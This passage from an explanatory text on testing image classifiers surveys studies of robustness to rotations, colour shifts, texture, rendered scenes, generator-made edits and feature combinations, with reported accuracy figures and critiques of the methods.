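Rotating a photograph of a bird can cut off its head, and a network that then mislabels the bird may be failing because of the missing content rather than the rotation. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues repeated their tests with each photograph on a larger black canvas, and trained new networks on the padded images. The results were worse with padding, which suggests that lost content had not caused most of the errors. The standard network scored 73.6% on unmodified padded photographs, 46.6% at random settings, 29.5% at the worst of ten random settings and 15.4% at the worst setting in the grid.

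Shifts in particular did more damage on the canvas. The grid's 25 shifts alone reduced accuracy to 28.0%, compared with 60.4% without the border. Training probably contributes to this. Networks normally train on random crops of each photograph, which gives them practice with off-centre objects. A network trained on padded images without random crops scored only 8.9% on the same shifts. The canvas results therefore rule out lost content as the cause, but they don't show how much of the weakness comes from the images a network was trained on.

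The range of settings needs to be checked separately, because a large enough change can alter the correct label. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Yang and colleagues require a model to give the same answer only across changes that would not affect the label a person gives. They suggest finding the limit by timing people as they label rotated pictures, and allowing only the angles at which people answer about as quickly as usual. The 30-degree limit is well within the safe range for house numbers, and probably for most objects in ImageNet.

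### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, rotating and shifting the training photographs at random. For the ResNet-50, this raised accuracy against the grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. The network trained this way was more accurate on randomly rotated and shifted photographs (68.6%) than on unmodified ones.

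It worked much better to draw ten random settings for each training photograph and train the network on the one with the highest loss. The resulting network scored 76.1% on unmodified photographs, 73.2% at random settings and 52.8% against the grid search, but training took about six times as long. When the network classified several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and gave the most common answer, the best version reached 56% against the grid search.

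Encouragingly, the network lost no accuracy on unmodified photographs, although methods that protect against small pixel changes often reduce it. Yang and colleagues prove that rotations and shifts need not involve this trade-off. If none of the allowed changes affects the correct label, then with unlimited data the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy is also the most accurate on ordinary images. Real training data is limited, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the ImageNet result, but the result is consistent with it.

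The same researchers also improved the training method by adding a penalty for giving different outputs to different versions of the same photograph. This raised accuracy against the grid on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 77.5%. Drawing 20 settings instead of ten helped only slightly and took about three times as long. Although the gradient search is too weak to measure a network's robustness, it can supply good training examples. With one form of the penalty, training on examples found by gradient gave 77.8%, compared with 75.9% for training on the worst of ten draws.

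Robustness to one family of image changes is a poor guide to robustness to another. On MNIST, a network trained to withstand small pixel changes had 1.2% accuracy against the grid of rotations and shifts, while an ordinary network had 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, pixel training raised accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0%, which is still too low to call the network robust.

Even after worst-of-ten training, the ImageNet network fails at some setting on about three in ten of the photographs it classifies correctly when they are unmodified. An engineer whose camera can tilt would therefore want to repeat the search after retraining.

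### Shifting hue and saturation

Colour changes make a second simple family. Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). They add one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

$$x^*_H = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1,\qquad x^*_S = \text{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x^*_V = x_V.$$

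Hue wraps around because it is a position on the colour wheel, and the clip keeps saturation between 0 and 1. For example, shifting the hue of an orange pixel (255, 128, 0) by half the wheel gives a strong blue (0, 128, 255). Lowering its saturation by 0.5 as well gives a pale blue (128, 191, 255). The largest component is 255 in all three colours.

The search is zeroth-order, meaning it uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Each try applies a random hue shift and a random saturation shift to the image, and the search stops when the network's predicted label changes or after 1,000 tries. The first try leaves saturation unchanged, and the allowed saturation shift then grows steadily until it covers almost the full range. The search therefore produces grey or garish images only if milder changes fail.

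Hosseini and Poovendran ran it on three networks for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Unmodified photographs | After the colour search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Trained to withstand small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Average and worst-case results differ here too. A single random hue change fooled the ordinary network on a little over 14% of the photographs, while lowering its accuracy to 5.7% took up to 1,000 tries per photograph. The 5.7% figure also combines mild and extreme changes, since a photograph counts as a failure whether the network misclassified it on the second try or the 900th.

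The same search succeeded much less often on ImageNet. Fazlija and colleagues ran it on 2,966 photographs against a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small pixel changes, and it caused errors on 14.2% of them. The choice of photographs probably explains some of the difference, because the researchers used only ones that the network had labelled correctly with very high confidence. A colour search on all of ImageNet would likely find more failures. The training can't explain the difference, because the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network with similar training fell to 8.4%.

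### When a colour change alters the correct label

Hosseini and Poovendran count a changed image only if a person would still give it the original label, but their search doesn't include a human check. They assume that colour doesn't affect the label, which is fair for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 but not when two labels differ mainly in colour, as with the lemon that turns into a lime. ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, and one for Granny Smith apples. Removing the colour from a picture of a red fox makes it harder to tell which fox it is, and a Granny Smith with its hue shifted to red looks like another kind of apple. For a network that classifies traffic lights, colour almost entirely determines the label. Shifting the hue of the lit lamp from red to green arguably changes the correct label, although the lamp's position still indicates red.

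Removing colour can also erase an object's outline, even when the value is held constant. A pure red sign with white letters has a value of 255 everywhere, because that is the largest component of both colours. If the saturation shift removes all the colour, every pixel becomes (255, 255, 255) and the letters disappear. Real signs seldom have such pure colours.

An engineer can check whether a colour change has altered the correct label by showing people only the changed picture and having them choose from the same list of labels as the network. If most of them choose the original label, the network's error is genuine. If most choose another label, or they can't agree, the image belongs outside the family, and the engineer can narrow the range of hues for that class or leave the class out.

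Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate only how real each picture looked, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Recoloured photographs from this search averaged −1.06 and unmodified ones 0.92, so people usually noticed the recolouring, though they may well have recognised the object.

### Rotation in vision-language models

The networks discussed so far in this section return one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models take a picture with a question and reply in words, and they now do many jobs that once needed a specialised classifier. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models can tell how far a picture is rotated.

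They rotated each of 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to choose the rotation from four options. They had first removed pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a table seen from directly above. Because of cost, they tested the strongest models on only 50 of the photographs. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without special prompting.

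| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

The human scores are probably slightly too high, because Niu and colleagues discarded any doubtful picture that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. But the gap on sideways pictures is far too large for this filtering to explain.

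Across the two sideways positions, the three models average between 45% and 50%, about what a model would score if it could tell that a picture was on its side but guessed which way it had been turned. A simpler test of an older model, GPT-4o, supports this explanation. GPT-4o only had to say whether a sideways picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 pictures and was right about half the time.

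Niu and colleagues gave some of the models captions, object outlines and maps of each object's distance from the camera, which produced small and inconsistent gains. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but its accuracy on sideways pictures kept shifting between the two directions, rising for one whenever it fell for the other.

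Taking a vote across four versions of each picture did help. The versions were turned further by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and GPT-4o estimated the rotation of each. Subtracting the extra turn from each answer and taking the most common result raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, which GPT-4o usually gets right, and these can outvote the other two. The method needs four questions per picture and works only if the possible rotations are known in advance.

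### Naming a rotation and recognising what is rotated

RotBench tests whether vision-language models can identify how a picture has been rotated, not whether they can recognise what is in it. A model that is shown a dog lying sideways across the frame may answer "dog" every time and still be unable to say which way the picture has turned. The ResNet-50 had to name the object, and rotation caused it to misidentify it.

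Naming an image's rotation and recognising the object despite it can conflict. A classifier that gives exactly the same output for every rotated version of a photograph is ideal by the standard of Yang and colleagues, but nobody could recover the angle from its output. A model can therefore be poor at naming rotations but excellent at recognising objects, or name every angle correctly and still mislabel the object.

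To measure recognition, an engineer would ask the model what the picture shows, once with the picture upright and once at each rotation, and compare the answers. The choice of angles also matters, because success at one range doesn't imply success at another. RotBench uses quarter turns, which are common when a phone records the wrong orientation, while the grid for the ResNet-50 stopped at 30 degrees, closer to the tilt of a carelessly held camera. Niu and colleagues expect arbitrary angles to be harder to name than quarter turns. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

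When Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism of photographs from the hue and saturation search, it rated 89% of them negatively and 96% of the unmodified photographs positively. GPT-4o is therefore good at noticing recoloured pictures but, as with rotation, noticing the change is different from recognising the object despite it. Finding out whether GPT-4o would still call a blue lemon a lemon would take the same kind of test as for rotation, with the colour-dependent classes left out.

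## Searching over textures, rendered scenes and edits described in words

An angle or a hue shift is a number, so a program can step through its values. Other changes that might confuse a classifier, such as a new surface on an object or a different breed of dog, have no such scale. Researchers search over these by moving textures from one image to another, rendering scenes from 3D models, or describing the change to an image generator in words.

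### A cat with the skin of an elephant

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes the ResNets, do the same. It used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It also used silhouettes and outline drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But networks tend to do badly on any kind of picture they haven't seen in training, so the silhouette and outline results don't show what networks rely on in photographs.

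The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, 10 for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, 3 for each category. A texture picture might show a patch of elephant skin or, for a manufactured object, many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined object and texture pictures into 1,280 cue-conflict images by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches the object picture and the statistics of its surface patterns match the texture picture.

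People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, they converted the ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories. They summarised the answers as a shape bias,

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

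| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they nearly always matched the shape. If people's labels are the standard, a network that calls the elephant-skinned cat an elephant is wrong. But Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, and the shape bias measure excludes answers that matched neither category.

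One possible cause is that ImageNet doesn't force a network to learn shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy on unmodified photographs was lower, at 60.2% rather than 76.1%, but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on the unmodified ones reached 76.7%.

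### Doubts about the texture test

The texture in a cue-conflict image covers the background as well as the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this favours texture in networks because they add up evidence from the whole picture. They also point out that the textures contain colours and pieces of outline, and that people responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged their answers towards shape.

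*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests the background objection by removing the texture outside the object's outline. This raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs raises it on the original images. Changing the background should not affect how well a network represents shape, so the score partly measures something else.

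The measured shape bias also depends on the scoring rule. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that convolutional networks' top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet labels matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, on average. When they counted only the test's own categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% under the first rule and 40% under the second, for the same networks and images. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, since 8% and 2% give the same score as 80% and 20%.

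Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. This low agreement makes it hard to say that a network should have ignored the textures.

Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They used 800 photographs, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. When they smoothed away fine surface detail, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, while people kept 76% with the 6-by-6 grid. They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and not on texture.

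The two treatments differed in strength, though. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter almost identical to the one in the comparison left about half of the texture. The comparison may therefore understate how much the ResNet-50 needs texture. The evidence that training matters is better because it compares networks under the same treatment. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle.

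Scores for later models vary widely. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues claimed the closest match to human shape and texture preferences up to that time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 68.2% for one version of InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, and one of the lowest shape biases in its comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4V. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders still rely mostly on texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while training guided by language shifts them towards shape. These results also come from cue-conflict images, so the doubts about the test apply to them too.

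### Rendering the scene

A 3D renderer can change an object's texture without changing the background. 3DB, a program by Leclerc and colleagues, can make this change and many others. The user supplies 3D models of objects the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in. Many of these environments are panoramic images of real places, which also determine how light falls on the object.

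The user then chooses the controls, which are the changes that 3DB may make. 3DB comes with more than ten kinds, including changes to the object's orientation and its distance from the camera, and users can write others. A search policy determines which combinations of settings to try. The simplest policy is a grid, as in the search over rotations and shifts. 3DB renders each scene, runs the classifier on the picture and records the output with the scene's settings. A dashboard then shows the scenes that the classifier got wrong and its average accuracy for each object or setting. A picture with a detailed background can take 15 seconds to render, so users usually spread the work over many machines.

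Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They placed objects from 16 classes in 20 environments, at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy on a grey pier was one-fifth of that in a factory yard, and the background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

They then put one coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst in buildings and cities. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it used the surroundings as a clue, since people keep mugs indoors. Clutter probably explains the result, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. The classifier also named things that weren't there, such as "birdhouse", its second most common answer for the mug by a pond. The program can vary several controls together, and in one case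 the researchers found an error that depended on both the background and the zoom.

For the texture study, Leclerc and colleagues covered household objects and fruit with seven animal skins, making 56 combinations. On pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original surface, the new skin reduced accuracy by 90% to 95%. Selecting pictures this way meant that accuracy started at 100% and could only fall, but the drop is far too large to be a selection effect. The classifier's answers matched the skin more often than the object, except for a pitcher, which it usually called a vase. The study also answers part of the objection by Burgert and colleagues, because the texture covered only the object. A mug with zebra stripes is also clearly a mug, whereas many of the cue-conflict images are hard to make out.

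### What is in the mug

The mug is also an example of how one search can lead to another. Leclerc and colleagues had recorded which parts of the mug were visible in each picture, and noticed that accuracy fell when the inside was in view. Most of the mugs in ImageNet's training photographs contain coffee, but the 3D mug was empty, so the classifier may have relied on coffee to recognize mugs.

To test this, they wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran a grid search over mixtures and viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its answers towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". Going from the idea to the result took one author less than a day.

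This is stronger evidence than a slice of misclassified photographs could give, because only the liquid changed. However, it concerns a single 3D mug, and the classifier's low accuracy on that mug against a white background shows that the mug was already unusual for it. Similarly, the classifier recognised the bowl in only 17.5% of its simplest renderings, although it recognised 84.0% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. An error on a rendered bowl may therefore come from that particular 3D model.

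### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

A classifier might also fail on a rendering because of something only renderings have, such as slightly wrong reflections. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues built the scenes in a real studio room, using an accurate 3D copy of the room with matching lighting for the renderings. They collected real objects that they had 3D models of, either from a public set or from their own 3D scanner, and adjusted the surfaces of the scanned models by hand to look more realistic.

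They ran 3DB in the virtual room and picked ten renderings of each object, five that the ResNet-18 got wrong and five that it got right. Then they put the real object in the same position in the real room. A phone app showed the rendering as a transparent layer over the camera's view, so they could line up the two before taking the photograph. They then ran the same classifier on the photographs.

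The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of the cases. Half of the renderings were failures by design, so agreement by chance would have been about 50%, whatever the classifier's accuracy on the photographs. But the 85% is an average over failures and successes, and the share of rendered failures that also occur in photographs could be higher or lower.

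Agreement was weaker for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Leclerc and colleagues suspect that the surfaces of the 3D models are the cause, since ordinary 3D scanning can't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the object's color. All the scenes in the check came from one carefully copied room, so agreement may be lower for the hundreds of downloaded environments in the background study.

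Someone also has to find or scan each object and choose which properties the search can vary. The search varied the liquid in the mug only because the researchers had thought to include it.

### Asking an image generator for more failures

Text-to-image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, remove the need for 3D models. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used Google's generator Imagen to search for failures without deciding in advance what to vary. For a label $y$ and a classifier $f$, they look for a description $z$ such that

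$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big),$$

where $x$ is a generated image. In words, the classifier should fail more often on images that fit the description than on images of the class in general.

The program begins with a plain request such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and generates images until the classifier has made enough mistakes. DeepMind's captioning model Flamingo describes the misclassified images in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower" and "the background is green". The program then adds these sentences to the original request, generates new images and measures the failure rate again. To find which detail matters, it tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives. Most slice discovery methods leave this retesting on new images to the user.

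The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on the three classes in the main experiment. A failure here means that none of the network's top three answers was the correct label or a closely related one.

| Request | Failures, plain request | Failures, with the added detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persian cat, with a green background | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

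The network was 497 times as likely to answer "bee" for a fly on a flower as for a fly in general, but the rate rose only from 0.0014% to 0.72%, and the network still passed the test on about 96% of the flies on flowers. None of the three confusions would meet the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues set for slices. Some of 36 further confusions, which were scored by the network's first answer alone, would meet it. The network answered "ping-pong ball" for 75% of white envelopes with a red dot and "Maltese dog" for 42% of white, fluffy feather boas.

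Rare confusions take many images to find this way. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to measure how often the network mistook one for a snow leopard. They still missed a worse case, Persian cats walking in snow, because the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to. The failure rate for those images was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for a green background.

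Most of the generated pictures are also easier than real ones. On ImageNet's test photographs, the same network failed on 16% of the Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish, but it failed on less than 1% of the images generated from the plain requests. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces typical, conservative pictures. Failure rates on generated pictures are therefore useful for comparing descriptions, but much less useful for estimating how often a network will fail in use.

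### Changing one thing in a real photograph

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) start from a real photograph and try to change only one thing in it. A captioning model first describes the photograph. A language model then rewrites the caption, changing the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the kind of picture (a photograph might become a painting). For a photograph of a dog sled pulled by huskies, one rewritten caption has schnauzers instead. The researchers trained the language model for this task on about 600 edited captions from GPT-3.5.

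An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then produces a version of the photograph to fit the new caption. Changing one word in a request normally changes the whole picture. To prevent this, the program first works out how the generator could have produced the original photograph, and reuses most of that process for the edited version. It tries several settings and uses CLIP to check that the image changed in the same way as the caption. The check is

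$$\frac{(E_I(x')-E_I(x))\cdot(E_T(c')-E_T(c))}{|E_I(x')-E_I(x)|\;|E_T(c')-E_T(c)|},$$

where $x$ and $c$ are the original image and caption, $x'$ and $c'$ are the edited ones, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ give their CLIP embeddings. The value is near 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely heavily on an object's surroundings. The figures are percentages of images each model labelled correctly.

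| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One word replaced at random | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| Edited by LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Changes to the background had the largest effect on the models' confidence, followed by changes to the kind of picture. To find failure modes, the researchers grouped similar edits within each class and looked for groups where the probability of the correct label changed most. The ResNet-50 relied on background colour to recognise howler monkeys, vehicle type to recognise seat belts, and dog breed to recognise dog sleds. The reliance on breed probably arose because the training photographs contained few sleds pulled by schnauzers. A search of the test set could have found it only if the set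 included such photographs.

These groups are small, however. The edited test set has 781 images, about 52 per class, across five kinds of edit, so a group of similar edits may contain only a handful of images and needs testing on new ones.

### When the generator makes the mistake

The main objection to both methods is that the generator may cause the apparent failure. If it draws a bee when the prompt describes a fly on a flower, a classifier that labels the image "bee" is right, but the program records a failure. The generator may also leave faint traces that people don't notice but that cause the classifier to make mistakes.

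Wiles and colleagues measured the first problem by generating 2,000 images, ten for each of 200 classes. Of these, 3.95% did not show the requested class, and 1.45% did not show anything from the same broader group. Both rates are higher than the 0.72% of flies on flowers that the network called bees. The generator may draw flies unusually well, so these averages may not apply to them. But the test used plain requests, and longer requests cause more mistakes. When they asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, they got a picture with a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

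Repeating a test with another image generator helps rule out the quirks of a single one. With 30 images per request from OpenAI's DALL·E 2, the network's misclassifications of flies as bees rose from zero to nine when the flies were on flowers, and its misclassifications of crayfish as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in nets. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from four to 16 for crayfish, but only from one to two for flies. The crayfish result therefore seems solid, while the failure rate for flies depends heavily on the generator.

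Real photographs are a better check, because no generator is involved. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs for each request. The network labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as chainlink fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. These numbers are small. If the flower made no difference, both bee labels would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time. If the net made no difference, all four fence labels would fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time.

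They ran a larger check on the 36 further confusions, using five ResNet-50s and 100 photographs for each request. The clearest success was flying robins, which the networks called hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. The rate for generated images of flying robins had been similar, at 7.35%. But for 30 of the 36 confusions, the networks didn't make the predicted mistake on any photograph, with or without the added detail.

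Wiles and colleagues attribute this to having too few photographs. That explanation works for confusions that occurred in 1% or fewer of the generated images, but not for the envelope with a red dot or the fluffy feather boa, where 100 matching photographs should have produced dozens of mistakes. Either the image search returned photographs that didn't fit the description, which is quite possible since nobody seems to have reviewed them, or the generated envelopes and boas were odd in a way real ones aren't. Someone could settle the question by looking through the photographs and keeping the ones that match, as Johnson and colleagues did when they checked the descriptions students had written.

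In a retraining experiment, Wiles and colleagues used captions from ImageNet-A to generate 9,536 images that a vision transformer misclassified, then added 80% of them to its training data. The transformer's accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, whereas the same treatment with ImageNet-A's real photographs had left a ResNet-50 below 2%. One reason may be that several generated images can share a caption, so the training set contained images similar to the test images. The transformer may also have learned what Imagen's pictures look like.

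### Checks on edited photographs

Editing real photographs lets researchers check whether regeneration alone lowers accuracy, which they can't do with images generated from scratch. Prabhu and colleagues ran the original photographs through the generator without changing the caption, and the second row of their table shows that accuracy hardly changed. The edited images could still contain flaws that affect accuracy, because an edit makes the generator invent new content, and any flaws are likely to be in the new parts.

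They also filtered the captions, rejecting any edit whose new word was too close in meaning to the label. On 500 edits labelled by hand, the filter caught 98.4% of those it should have rejected, and 97.2% of its rejections were correct. The edits it missed tended to remove the labelled object by accident. For example, in one photograph labelled "space bar", the edit removed the space bar by changing a typewriter into a painting.

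Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited images. On average, they rated realism 4.2 out of 5 and faithfulness to the requested edit 3.7. Background edits scored lowest on faithfulness, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the image. Background edits also affected the classifiers most, so some of their effect may come from unrequested changes.

The participants found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. Prabhu and colleagues consider this a good result, but the remaining 5% could account for much of the drop in accuracy, which is only 4 to 8 points. Suppose that 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object and that the classifier correctly stops giving the old label. The ResNet-50 was right on about 80% of the unedited photographs, so this would lower its measured accuracy by up to 4 points, out of a total drop of 5.8. It could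 explain the entire 4.2-point drop for ConvNeXt and about a third of the 8-point drop for CLIP. These are upper limits, and the 5% is a rough estimate from 50 images. But anyone who uses such a test to measure how fragile a classifier is should first have people check the labels of all the misclassified images, as Vasudevan and colleagues did for ImageNet. With fewer than 800 images, this would take an afternoon.

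### Newer editors and stricter rules

Image editors have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion, and researchers now also use them to test vision-language models. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to change one visual concept at a time, for example by replacing the seagulls in a photograph with pigeons. To address the problem with LANCE's background edits, the method checks where the picture has changed. One program finds the object to be edited and another traces its outline. The method accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the outline and very little outside it. This catches a stray change to the sky, but not new birds that don't look like pigeons, so the label still needs a separate check.

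Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to change the correct answer on purpose. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) does this to make training data for vision-language models, but the method would suit a search for failures equally well. It starts from a photograph with a multiple-choice question, and a model picks a wrong answer that a single local edit could make true. The instructions require that the edit make the new answer unambiguously right and the old one unambiguously wrong, and they rule out details too small to see. In such a test, a model that keeps giving the old answer has clearly failed, whereas LANCE relies on the old answer still being correct.

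The editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, or 86.6%. The run took about 17 hours and cost 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per successful edit. This success rate can't be compared directly with LANCE's 95%, which measures whether people still accept the label. An engineer with a suspicion about schnauzers could generate 300 edited images of dog sleds for about 45 yuan, and most of the effort would go into checking them.

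## Failures that need a combination of features

LANCE edits one thing in a photograph at a time. This makes the cause of an error easy to identify, but it misses errors that occur only when two things change together. Suppose a classifier recognises a bus in fog and a bus at night, but labels a bus in fog at night as a lorry. An engineer who tested fog and darkness separately would conclude that the classifier handles both.

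A combination failure is an error that appears when two or more features are present together but not when each is present alone. For example, a classifier might mislabel a bus on a foggy night but label it correctly in daytime fog and on a clear night. If it also mislabelled the bus in daytime fog, fog alone would explain the error.

### Telling a combination from a coincidence

The test uses four versions of a single photograph: the original, one with fog, one with darkness and one with both. The classifier has a combination failure if it misclassifies only the last version.

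Accuracy figures for whole groups need more care, because two separate weaknesses also lower accuracy when they meet. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of ordinary bus photographs correctly, but only 80% in fog and 80% at night. Fog then spoils one in nine of the photographs that the classifier would otherwise get right, and so does darkness. If fog and darkness affect photographs independently, accuracy in fog at night should be

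$$0.90 \times \frac{0.80}{0.90} \times \frac{0.80}{0.90} \approx 0.71.$$

So an accuracy of 71% would not be a sign of a combination failure, even though it is lower than the 80% accuracy for each feature alone. An accuracy of 30% would be a sign of one, because the features' separate weaknesses could not easily explain so many errors.

A combination failure can occur even when the effects of the two features simply add up. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 3 points, and fog and darkness each reduce that lead by 2. Either one alone leaves the correct label ahead by 1 point, but both together put it behind by 1. Such failures are probably common, since any two changes that each reduce the correct label's lead may together eliminate it.

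### An orange in front of a mountain

Leclerc and colleagues found a failure that depends on both background and zoom using 3DB, their program for rendering objects in scenes the user chooses. They tested a ResNet-18 on a 3D model of an orange with different combinations of background and zoom, averaging the accuracy over random poses. At 2x zoom, the classifier was generally very accurate, but it failed in front of one mountain landscape. The landscape was well lit, so darkness does not explain the failure. The researchers note that they would have missed it if they had not looked at background and zoom together.

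Averages for one feature at a time can easily hide such a case. Suppose a test covers 20 backgrounds at five zooms each, and the classifier fails only at one zoom in front of one mountain. Its average accuracy is 95% for that zoom and 80% for that mountain. An engineer would probably ignore the 95% and might blame the mountain for the 80%, although the classifier recognises the orange there at the other four zooms.

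### Combinations in a fixed dataset

Casper and colleagues object that a test set "cannot" reveal adversarial combinations of features. This is true of combinations that the set lacks, and how many it lacks depends on how often features appear together. If two independent features each appear in 1% of images, both appear in 0.01%, or about 5 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But failure modes often concern a single class, and each class has only 50 validation images, so the expected number of examples in a class is 0.005. An engineer would need about 200 validation sets of this size to expect one example.

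We can expect ten examples among a class's 50 images only if the combination occurs in at least 20% of them. Two independent, equally common features would then each have to appear in about 45% of the images, so neither would be very unusual.

Some features of real images occur together much more often than chance would suggest, so test sets can reveal failures that need the more common combinations. HiBug2 found many combinations of three tags on which models performed poorly in an ordinary dataset, and CB-SLICE found groups of errors that came from unusual combinations of concepts.

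Rare combinations of features probably matter most. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) argues that a classifier is much more likely to fail on subgroups that were rare in its training data. Labelled test images of those subgroups are also rare and expensive to collect. A rare subgroup may later become common, for example if a company starts selling its cars in a snowier country.

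A larger dataset helps because it contains more examples of rare combinations. If two independent features each appear in 1% of the 5 billion images in LAION-5B, 500,000 images would contain both. But somebody still has to know which combination to look for, and then check the labels.

### Counting combination failures

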